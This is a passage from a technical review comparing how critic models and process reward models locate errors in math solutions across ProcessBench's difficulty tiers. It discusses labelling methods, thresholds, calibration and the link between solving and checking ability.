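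A critic that is stricter on every solution also rejects more correct work. Changing the wording of the prompt can be enough to cause this. When Zhou and colleagues told the very small Qwen3-1.7B to be more critical, its location accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 22.2%, but its acceptance rate fell from 96.4% to 76.7%. The location score still rose from 30.2 to 34.5 because it is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which gives more weight to the lower one. A user whose solutions were mostly correct would be worse off with the higher-scoring prompt.

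Their full method, VerifySteer, tries to avoid this trade. A small classifier first estimates from the hidden state whether the solution is correct. The method then pushes the critic towards strictness or leniency accordingly, and only at paragraph breaks where the hidden state does not already point that way. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode off and the more critical prompt:

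| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location accuracy, prompt only | 58.5 | 66.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Acceptance rate, prompt only | 94.3 | 85.0 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Location score, prompt only | 72.2 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| Location score, VerifySteer | 76.3 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

VerifySteer raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 69.9 to 72.3 by better controlling the model's strictness. A majority vote over four reviews scored about the same but took four times as much computation. Qwen3-8B improved at every difficulty level, but the gap between its scores on GSM8K and Omni-MATH widened from 6.2 points to 7.7.

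The first two rows of the table matter more for measuring difficulty. Qwen3-8B located the same share of errors on GSM8K and Omni-MATH, and its decline came entirely from rejecting more correct solutions. In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B's location accuracy fell from 68.6% to 29.0%, while its acceptance rate fell only from 96.9% to 88.0%. Location accuracy alone shows a large effect of difficulty on Llama-3.3-70B and none on Qwen3-8B. But a model can keep up its location accuracy on harder problems by rejecting solutions more readily, including correct ones.

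A fairer comparison would hold the acceptance rate constant. A researcher could sample 16 reviews of each solution and reject the solution only if at least k of them report an error. For a rejected solution, the predicted error would be the step reported most often. The researcher would use half the solutions in each tier to choose the k that brings the acceptance rate closest to 90%, then measure location accuracy on the other half. If accuracy still fell from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, a change in strictness would be a much less likely explanation.

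## Whether process reward models decline in step with solving

On ProcessBench, many process reward models (PRMs) that score every step in a single pass perform worst on hard problems, as we would expect if checking a solution depends on being able to solve the problem. How steeply a PRM declines depends heavily on its training labels. From easy problems to hard ones, the performance of a PRM trained on human labels fell much less than its starting model's performance at solving. PRMs built from the same model with one kind of automatic label declined about as fast as solving did.

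### How a PRM learns and how it names a step

To build a PRM, researchers take a language model and train it on solutions with labelled steps. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct judges each paragraph when it reaches the paragraph's end. If r is the score, between 0 and 1, and y is the label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for that step is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

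A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Lightman and colleagues instead trained their model to predict the label as the next word after each step, which yields the same kind of score.

The first wrong step is usually taken to be the first one that a PRM scores below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is the natural choice, but a PRM can favour one label over the other. Lightman and colleagues noticed that theirs slightly favoured positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if its probability of being negative was above 20%. For two PRMs from Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest location score on GSM8K, then applied it to all four tiers.

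Because the rule stops at the first low score, a single false alarm rejects a correct solution. A PRM with an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step would accept 86% of correct five-step solutions and 76% of correct nine-step ones.

### Monte Carlo labels on hard problems

Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers use Monte Carlo labelling. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and tried two kinds of label: a soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

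Take the cosine solution from earlier, whose first error is the false identity in step 2, and suppose the counts came out as follows:

| Cut off after | Continuations that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

One continuation corrected the wrong sign in step 2, so the hard labels place the first error in step 3, one step late. The soft labels fall sharply at step 2, but a PRM trained on them still learns to score that step slightly above zero.

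Harder problems bring the opposite mistake, because even a correct step may leave the model with little chance of finishing. The table gives the chance that a correct step gets a hard label of 0 with eight continuations:

| Success rate of continuations | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

The last row corresponds to the problem about tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which Lightman and colleagues' generator solved 0.1% of the time. The correct opening line of a solution to it would almost certainly get a label of 0. Zhang and colleagues drop every step after the first 0, so a PRM could learn from such a solution only that a correct opening line is wrong.

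Drawing more continuations does not solve the problem. With 100 continuations, a correct step with a 5% success rate would be labeled 0 only 0.6% of the time. But a wrong step that the model repairs 2% of the time would be labeled 1 87% of the time, compared with 15% for eight continuations. Labeling wrong steps as correct probably also becomes more common as problems get harder, since flawed solutions reach the right answer more often on ProcessBench's harder tiers.

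Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule but have the same fault. A correct step on a hard problem might get 0.05, while a wrong step on an easy problem might get 0.30 because the model often repairs it. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels from the same data; both had an average location score of 40.2. They argue that Monte Carlo labels train a value model, which predicts future success instead of judging the current step.

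### Scores from grade school to olympiad level

Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs on ProcessBench. The table shows location scores for four of them, with GPT-4o as a critic for comparison. The last column is the Omni-MATH score divided by the GSM8K score.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 30% |
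| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 31% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 50% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 65% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 68% |

Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the RLHFlow model roughly follows its method. Math-Shepherd keeps a larger share of its score than Skywork-PRM-7B mainly because it starts so low, and on Omni-MATH the two are less than three points apart. The PRM trained on human labels starts slightly below Skywork-PRM-7B but ends with more than twice Skywork's score, and it keeps nearly as large a share of its score as GPT-4o does. Zheng and colleagues report that existing PRMs decline more than critics do, but the result for the human-labeled PRM suggests that the single-pass design is not the cause.

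These PRMs fail in different ways, as the two parts of the location score show. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B's location accuracy fell from 61.8% to 14.0%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. Its acceptance rate fell from 82.9% to 41.9%, so it also rejected most of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH. The human-labelled PRM's location accuracy fell from 53.1% to 29.8%, but its acceptance rate fell only from 95.3% to 86.3%. On Omni-MATH, it raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, which accepted 65.6% of correct solutions, but it also located fewer errors.

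Longer solutions account for little of Skywork-PRM-7B's false alarms. If it had flagged correct steps at the same rate on OlympiadBench as on GSM8K, it would have accepted about 73% of the correct solutions there, but it accepted 31.9%.

### Whether the threshold is to blame

A threshold tuned on GSM8K might be wrong for harder problems. If a PRM scored all steps lower on olympiad problems but still separated good steps from bad ones, a lower threshold would restore its performance. Zheng and colleagues tested this by choosing the best threshold for each tier using that tier's own labels, which gives an upper bound on performance with a single threshold per tier.

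| Skywork-PRM-7B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from GSM8K | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Best threshold for each tier | 70.8 | 54.4 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, the new threshold recovered 2.1 of the 49.8 points lost relative to GSM8K. The acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 58.1%, but location accuracy barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.4%. A poorly chosen threshold therefore explains some of the false alarms but almost none of the missed or misplaced errors.

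This test does not rule out every problem with thresholds, because problems within a tier also differ. Suppose that a PRM has learned to predict success, and that the third step is the first error in both an easy problem, where the first three steps score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, and a hard one, where they score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 finds the error in the easy problem and one of 0.05 finds it in the hard problem, but no single threshold finds both. Choosing the step with the largest proportional fall from the previous step would find both. Zheng and colleagues did not try such a rule, and it would be an easy way to learn whether PRMs with Monte Carlo labels contain more information about errors than their published scores suggest.

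### Changing only the labels

The PRMs that Zheng and colleagues compared differ in their starting models and training data as well as in their labels. Zhang and colleagues removed some of these differences by training several PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Two of them used the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from Monte Carlo continuations and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and judged its steps. A third PRM used human labels from PRM800K, and a fourth used the published Math-Shepherd training data.

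| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K: location / acceptance | OlympiadBench: location / acceptance | Omni-MATH: location / acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Monte Carlo, same solutions | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |

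The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The Monte Carlo PRM located more errors than the judge-labelled PRM on GSM8K, by 18 points, but only about half as many on the two olympiad-level tiers. It also rejected more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which is what one would expect if sound steps in hard problems had been labelled wrong in its training data.

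The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem. It accepted nearly all the correct solutions in every tier, but by Omni-MATH it located almost none of the errors. Monte Carlo labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient on hard problems. One possible reason is the choice of training problems. If a model can solve most of them, its continuations will seldom fail after a correct step but will often reach the right answer even after a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and the two sets of Monte Carlo labels also came from different models.

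The human labels covered only problems from MATH, yet they produced the best PRM on both olympiad-level tiers with less than a third as many samples as the two larger sets. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the 860,000. It did about as well as the judge-labelled PRM and much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The two methods disagreed about most of the solutions, although some of those disagreements must have been the judge's mistakes.

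### Setting the scores beside solve rates

All four of these PRMs are derived from one model, so their decline can be compared with that model's decline at solving. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's solve rates on three of the four source datasets, but not on Omni-MATH.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 95.2 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 44% |
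| Location score as a PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 74% |
| Location score as a PRM, judge labels | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 65% |
| Location score as a PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 26% |
| Location score as a PRM, Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 22% |

The human-labelled PRM's location score declined much more slowly than the model's solve rate, in both percentage points and odds. From GSM8K to OlympiadBench, the solve rate fell by 53.6 points and the location score by 17.5. Because percentages near 95% and near 50% are hard to compare, odds (the ratio of successes to failures) are also useful. The odds of solving a problem fell by a factor of 28, and the odds of locating an error fell by a factor of 2.

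The PRM with Monte Carlo labels declined roughly in step with solving, but whether it declined faster or slower depends on the scale. Its location score fell by 54.6 points, almost the same drop as in the solve rate. Proportionally, the score fell faster than the solve rate, but the odds of locating an error fell by a factor of 12, which is slower than the odds of solving.

GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. It solved 92.9% of GSM8K and 43.3% of OlympiadBench, keeping 47% of its solve rate on the harder problems. As a critic, it kept 65% of its score for locating the first wrong step. So the tendency for checking to decline more slowly than solving isn't limited to PRMs or to this one starting model.

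A model can also solve a problem without being able to check a solution to it. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to act as a critic, it located 15.5% of the errors in GSM8K solutions, although it solves 95.2% of the problems in that dataset. Training on PRM800K raised the share of errors it located to 53.1%. PRM training seems to add a skill partly separate from solving, which may be why that skill declines more slowly than solving as problems get harder.

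#### What a few tiers can show

Solving and checking can be compared on only three of ProcessBench's four tiers. Three tiers are enough to show whether solving or checking fell further, but not how one depends on the other. Both fell most between MATH and OlympiadBench, but any two quantities that decline with difficulty will look related across three points. Solution length and the models that wrote the solutions also change from tier to tier.

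The two measurements don't use the same sample of problems either. The solve rates cover whole test sets, while ProcessBench contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Solve rates also count right answers reached through flawed reasoning. A rough correction is to assume that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's right answers contain errors as often as those of all the ProcessBench generators together. Its rate of fully correct solutions would then fall from about 92% on GSM8K to 28% on OlympiadBench, so it would keep 31% of its GSM8K rate instead of 44%. This steeper decline strengthens the result for human labels and brings solving closer to the Monte Carlo PRMs.

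A much better test would group the problems within one tier by the starting model's solve rate. If the PRM located errors equally well in problems its starting model always solved and in those it never solved, solving ability would not be what limits it. The tier averages can't distinguish this case from one where the PRM fails on exactly the problems its starting model can't solve.

Two published examples suggest that a PRM's ability to find errors would track solve rates only loosely. Lightman and colleagues show a flawed solution to a factoring problem with a solve rate of 4.5%. It treats x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares and writes (x² + 2)(x² − 2), which equals x⁴ − 4. Their PRM caught the mistake. In a word problem about dog walkers, with a solve rate of 17.6%, the solution has to simplify −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x. It subtracts 12x from the left side only, then subtracts 12x again in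 the next line and gets x = 2 instead of x = 5. The PRM missed this error, although checking it takes only school algebra. Like the PRM800K examples discussed earlier, these two were hand-picked.

### Choosing among solutions

Researchers often evaluate PRMs by best-of-N selection instead. A generator writes N solutions to a problem, and the PRM scores each one, usually by multiplying the scores of the solution's steps. The metric is how often the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer.

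Lightman and colleagues grouped problems into five levels by solve rate, and their process reward model (PRM) chose solutions better than their outcome reward model at every level. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the number of candidate solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly, while the PRM's performance held steady. Larger pools helped most on the hardest problems, where a generator may need many attempts to produce one correct solution.

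None of this shows that a PRM locates errors as well on hard problems as on easy ones. In best-of-N, a PRM only has to rank solutions to the same problem, so it can choose well even if all its scores are too low. If a correct solution scores 0.02 and a flawed one 0.001, the PRM selects the right one, but the error-location rule would probably reject both. The PRM also doesn't have to locate the error in the flawed solution. Zhang and colleagues found that in many existing PRMs, a large proportion of the lowest step scores fall on the final answer, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the answer instead of the reasoning. Best-of-N also gives full credit for a right answer reached through flawed reasoning.

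Their own tests show that the two evaluations have little in common. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The outcome reward model in the table comes from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, which gives identical majority-vote results for the same generator.

| Share of problems answered correctly | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95.2 | 83.6 | 41.6 |
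| Majority vote of eight | 96.7 | 87.1 | 44.4 |
| Chosen by PRM, human labels | 96.9 | 86.9 | 44.0 |
| Chosen by PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 97.0 | 87.6 | 43.6 |
| Chosen by outcome reward model | 97.9 | 88.5 | 49.9 |
| At least one of the eight correct | 98.1 | 92.0 | 59.6 |

On OlympiadBench, the PRMs trained on human and Monte Carlo labels are 0.4 points apart when choosing among solutions, although their scores for locating errors on that tier differ by 31 points. Across seven datasets, the Monte Carlo PRM averaged 65.9% and the human-labelled one 64.9%, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. Neither beat a simple majority vote, at 66.2%. The outcome reward model did better than all of them on all three datasets in the table even though it cannot locate errors, so this test cannot be measuring error location. The comparison between the two kinds of model is not a fair one, because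 the outcome reward model was trained on different data.

Best-of-N results hint at an effect of difficulty when compared with the best possible choice. On GSM8K, a perfect choice would score 2.9 points higher than a single attempt, and the human-labelled PRM gained 1.7 of those points, or 59%. It gained 39% of the available points on MATH and 13% on OlympiadBench. Choosing among solutions therefore seems to get harder too, although correct solutions are also rarer in the pools for hard problems, so there are more wrong ones to pick.

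### Scores as forecasts of success

Some users read a PRM's score as the chance that a solution will end with the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested that reading on the 500 MATH problems in MATH500 and on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They had six generators write partial solutions and finish each one eight times, then compared each one's success rate with its score from Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

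The scores were usually too high. Expected calibration error, a standard measure, groups similar predictions and averages the gaps between predicted and actual success. It was higher on the AIME problems than on MATH500 for five of the six generators. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it rose from 0.11 to 0.51. It fell only for the smallest generator, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that almost never solved an AIME problem, from 0.28 to 0.24. By another measure, based on squared errors, overestimates made up at least 96% of the total error on AIME for every generator.

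The errors matter when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 2 attempts for p = 0.9 and 90 for p = 0.05. When Park and colleagues set the number of attempts from the original scores, with a maximum of 64, the system made little more than one attempt per AIME problem. The Qwen model's accuracy was then 14%, compared with 27% when it always made 64 attempts and the PRM chose among them. Further training on success rates from 500 MATH problems cut the PRM's calibration error on AIME to 0.07.

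A PRM that judges correctness should give a high score to a correct opening step in an AIME solution, even if the generator will almost certainly fail later. That score counts as a large overestimate when measured against the chance of success, but it does not show that the PRM approves wrong steps on hard problems. Lowering it to match the chance of success could make errors harder to locate by pushing sound steps below the threshold.

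Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of the overestimates. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the chance that the model used for Monte Carlo labelling would finish the solution correctly, and q₂ the same chance for the model now being scored. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is the PRM's prediction error, and the second is the difference in ability between the two models. If the labelling model would succeed 60% of the time and the scored model 10%, the estimate from a PRM that had learned its labels perfectly would still be 50 percentage points too high.

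They measured both parts on mathematics problems with images. When the same model supplied the labels and the test continuations, errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, especially on an unfamiliar dataset. Unfamiliar problems are not necessarily harder, so the experiment does not isolate difficulty. But the second part exists only because the labels predict success. Whether a step is correct does not depend on which model writes the next one, which is a good reason to train on judgements of correctness when the aim is to locate errors.

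### PRMs that write out their checks

If scoring in a single pass hurts PRMs on hard problems, a PRM that reasons before scoring should do better on them. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model, ThinkPRM, which works through a solution in writing and marks each step correct or incorrect. It is similar to a critic model but is trained specifically for the task. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview write reviews of PRM800K solutions, discarded any review that disagreed with the human labels, and trained several reasoning models on 1,000 of the remaining reviews, which cover about 8,000 labelled steps.

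For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained an ordinary single-pass PRM from the same starting model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. In best-of-N selection on MATH problems, ThinkPRM's advantage came mainly at levels 3 to 5 of the dataset's five difficulty levels. It showed a similar advantage on the harder questions in a set of graduate-level physics problems. They attribute this to ThinkPRM's ability to reason about harder solutions. The evidence is thin because they used only 100 MATH problems, about 20 per level, so one problem changes a level's result by around five points. Best-of-N also does not test whether the model can locate an error.

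ThinkPRM also beat the single-pass PRM on ProcessBench by up to 8 points. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions, its lead grew to 15 points when the researchers prompted it to recheck its work. An untrained reasoning model used as a critic got worse after about 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so extra reasoning alone was not enough, and ThinkPRM's training seems to have helped it use that reasoning well. But Khalifa and colleagues report scores for only the two hardest ProcessBench tiers. The same models' scores on the easier tiers, GSM8K and MATH, would show whether written reasoning makes the decline less steep or just raises performance at every level.

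## Separating difficulty from what rises with it

Nearly every critic and PRM does worse on ProcessBench's harder tiers, but the tiers differ in more than difficulty. Each of the other differences in the table could lower a verifier's score even if difficulty had no effect.

| What changes | From GSM8K to Omni-MATH | How it could lower scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | Grade school to olympiad | The verifier lacks an idea that the step depends on |
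| Number of steps | Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps, then 8.6 | There are more sound steps to flag by mistake |
| Generators | Four large models wrote 11% of flawed solutions, then 47% | Stronger models may make subtler mistakes |
| Kind of error | Not recorded | Missing arguments may replace slips in arithmetic |
| Label reliability | One expert's answer matches the label for 87% of flawed solutions, then 79% | More correct verdicts count as wrong |
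| Exposure in training | Probably greatest for GSM8K and MATH, which date from 2021 | A verifier that remembers the answer can reject a wrong one without reading the argument |

Suppose that a verifier catches 85% of wrong steps when it reaches them but also flags 4% of sound steps. It would locate a first error in the third step 78% of the time and one in the fifth step 72% of the time, because it would have more sound steps to wrongly flag before reaching the later error.

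The change of generators could matter more. The four weaker models that Zheng and colleagues left out of the two hardest tiers wrote 46% of the flawed GSM8K solutions. The four large models in the table are Llama-3.1-70B and three 72-billion-parameter Qwen models. If a verifier located 50% of the large models' errors and 80% of the other models' errors, regardless of the problem, its location accuracy would fall from 77% on GSM8K to 66% on Omni-MATH.

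Exposure in training is harder to measure. Pandit and colleagues chose mostly open-ended problems for Hard2Verify, partly because a verifier has an unfair advantage if it has already seen the question or its answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a comparison of models as solvers and verifiers, found that AIME problems did not fit the trend for other tasks, and suggests that some models had trained on similar problems. Exposure also covers the kinds of problems a PRM was trained on. The PRM trained on PRM800K learned only from MATH problems, so the olympiad tiers were both harder and less familiar to it.

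Six things change together across only four tiers, so the tier averages cannot show how much each one contributes. Separating their contributions requires varying difficulty within a single collection of solutions.

### Accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones

Zhou and colleagues come closest to doing this. Their difficulty score, d(x), averages the solve rates of 15 models. They took 2,347 problems from eight mathematics test sets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, and used all 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Each generator attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers selected eight of those solutions for checking, four with the right answer and four with a wrong one where possible. A verifier read the problem and one solution, wrote an explanation, and gave a single verdict on the whole solution without naming a step.

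They then compared four equal groups of problems, from hardest to easiest. Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions as the problems got easier, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The same pattern appeared across model families and in multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and logic. In mathematics, acceptance also rose on easier problems when a 235-billion-parameter model did the checking and when the researchers changed the verifier's prompt.

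Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in acceptance to mistakes in the verifier's own solving. A verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the solution's, so it rejects a correct solution if its own answer is wrong. One example is the problem about Alice and Bob's coloured balls, on which a PRM also missed an error in PRM800K. The 15 models solved it 7.5% of the time on average. A small Qwen model got the right answer, 1/3, and GPT-4o checked its work. GPT-4o accepted that Bob can pick any of six balls and that two of them make the bags match, which gives 2/6, or 1/3, but then put the answer at 1/5 and rejected the solution.

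To see how common such mistakes are, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct solutions from each difficulty group and had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reviews of them. On hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solving in 39.1% of the false rejections, which leaves most of them unexplained. Even where the verifier made a mistake, the mistake may not have caused the rejection. The earlier study of strictness in Qwen3-8B found reviews that seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached, and the verifier's wrong answer could be part of such a justification.

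Comparing answers would explain why acceptance falls while rejection does not. Suppose a verifier only solves each problem itself and checks whether its answer matches the solution's, and that it solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. It would accept 90% of correct solutions to easy problems and 40% to hard ones. But it would reject nearly all wrong solutions to both, because two wrong answers to an open-ended problem seldom match.

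Three-option questions provide a test, since wrong answers to them often coincide. A verifier that always chose a wrong option would reject every correct solution and accept about half of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate on correct solutions and its rejection rate on wrong ones would average about 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on hard logic questions, some of which had three options.

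### Errors by stronger generators

However, verifiers must do more than compare answers, because a verifier that only did that would reject wrong solutions at about the same high rate whoever wrote them. Zhou and colleagues found that the rejection rate varied widely between generators. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The acceptance rate for correct solutions depended much less on the generator, staying mostly above 70% and rising slightly when stronger models wrote the solutions.

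To make the generators comparable, the researchers measured rejection only on problems for which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, and randomly drew one wrong solution per problem from each generator. They measured acceptance the same way, using correct solutions. They repeated the random draw eight times and averaged the results.

Weaker models make mistakes that are easier to see. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two people, each choosing at random from the first six primes, get numbers with an even sum. Its solution correctly stated that 2 and an odd prime have an odd sum, but then counted that case as even, adding 1/36, 10/36 and 25/36 to get a probability of 1 instead of 26/36. A verifier can reject this solution just by noticing the contradiction, and Qwen2.5-72B did reject it. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions,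 basic mistakes in calculation or mathematical fact, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these surface errors as generators got stronger.

Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the effect. If the key is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. This would happen more often with strong generators, which find the true answer more often. It is unlikely to explain most of the fall from 68% to 17%, but rechecking a sample of the solutions that were marked wrong and accepted by the verifier would show how much it contributes.

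Zhou and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, as verifiers with extended reasoning switched on. Both accepted more correct solutions on easier problems, as the other models did, but unlike those models they also rejected more wrong solutions on easier problems. They still found errors by stronger generators harder to catch. The result comes from only two models of one family, but the strongest critics on ProcessBench are also reasoning models, so they may well find errors harder to detect as problems get harder.

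### Why ProcessBench shows a different decline

On ProcessBench, most verifiers became less accurate at locating the first wrong step as problems got harder, including verifiers that do not reason at length. There are three likely reasons why this appears to conflict with the flat rejection rates.

A verifier that gets a different answer has a reason to reject the solution but may be unable to identify the wrong step. Its rejection rate could therefore stay constant while its accuracy in locating errors fell. The earlier results from Wu and colleagues for four critics on GSM8K and OlympiadBench fit this explanation.

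The two studies also decide differently which solutions are correct. Zhou and colleagues relied on the final answer, so they counted a verifier as mistaken when it found a real error in a solution with the right answer. Such solutions are more common on harder problems, so the fall in acceptance is partly an artefact of this method. Their sampling may add to the effect, because when a weak model got the right answer only once in 64 attempts, they included that attempt, and such a rare success is more likely than most to be a lucky guess.

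Zheng and colleagues tested five of the same 15 verifiers on ProcessBench, where human labels remove most of this artefact. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, rejected most correct solutions even on GSM8K, so their results show little about the effect of difficulty. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the acceptance rates for correct solutions fell by only about six points for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, but by 26 for GPT-4o. So difficulty, or something that rises with it, does make some verifiers reject more correct solutions.

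The third source is the generators. ProcessBench relies more on large models in its harder tiers, and their errors are probably harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues used the same 15 generators throughout, but their difficulty groups are not perfectly matched either. Strong models seldom fail on easy problems, so weaker models wrote most of the wrong solutions in the easiest group. That should have raised the rejection rate in that group, but it showed no clear rise. For solutions by any one generator, errors on easy problems might even be harder to catch than errors on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues could settle this by applying the filter they used to compare generators separately to each difficulty group.

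### Solving skill and checking skill

If a verifier fails because it cannot solve the problem, better solvers should be better verifiers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports a strong correlation, across tasks, between how accurately models solve and how accurately they verify. Some of that correlation could arise without any checking. If accuracy means the share of verdicts that are right, a verifier that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the solver, so its accuracy rises on easier tasks.

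The improvement a solver gets from verification is more informative. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found essentially no correlation between this gain and solver accuracy when models checked their own answers, but a positive correlation when a different model did the checking. A model that solves a task well therefore doesn't necessarily benefit from checking its own work on that task.

Zhou and colleagues compared the 15 models within narrow bands of difficulty. They scored each verifier by the average of its acceptance and rejection rates, and found three patterns in mathematics:

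| Average solve rate of the problems, d(x) | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 (hard) | Better solving stops helping | Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both score about 70% as verifiers |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | Checking improves steadily with solving | A model that solves about 50% scores about 70%, while Qwen3-32B solves about 80% and scores about 75% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 (easy) | Equally good solvers differ as verifiers | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solve nearly all the problems, but their scores differ by about 10 points |

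Their explanation for the hard band is that even the best of these models does not solve such problems reliably enough to check solutions to them well. Every strong model can solve the problems in the easy band, so the differences there must come from something else, such as the ability to notice a subtle mistake in another model's work.

The evidence for three separate patterns is weaker than the evidence for a general connection. The correlation was above 0.9 in the medium band and below 0.85 in the others. But with only 15 models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.60 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.85 and from about 0.72 to 0.97 for one of 0.9. Even in the medium band, the effect is modest. In the example, solving scores 30 points higher come with checking scores only five points higher.

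#### Checking problems that the same model failed to solve

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested whether a model checks solutions poorly on the problems it fails to solve, which a comparison between models cannot show. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, they had GPT-4 and GPT-5 try to solve 400 GSM8K problems and 400 MATH problems from ProcessBench, then find the first error in ProcessBench's solutions to the same problems. They ran each task three times.

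| Share of solutions judged exactly right | Problems the model solved | Problems it did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

The gaps are large and statistically significant, but they are hard to interpret because the models in the study located only 4.7% to 10.0% of the errors in flawed solutions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o located 70.0% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH. Picking a step at random would locate about 16% on GSM8K.

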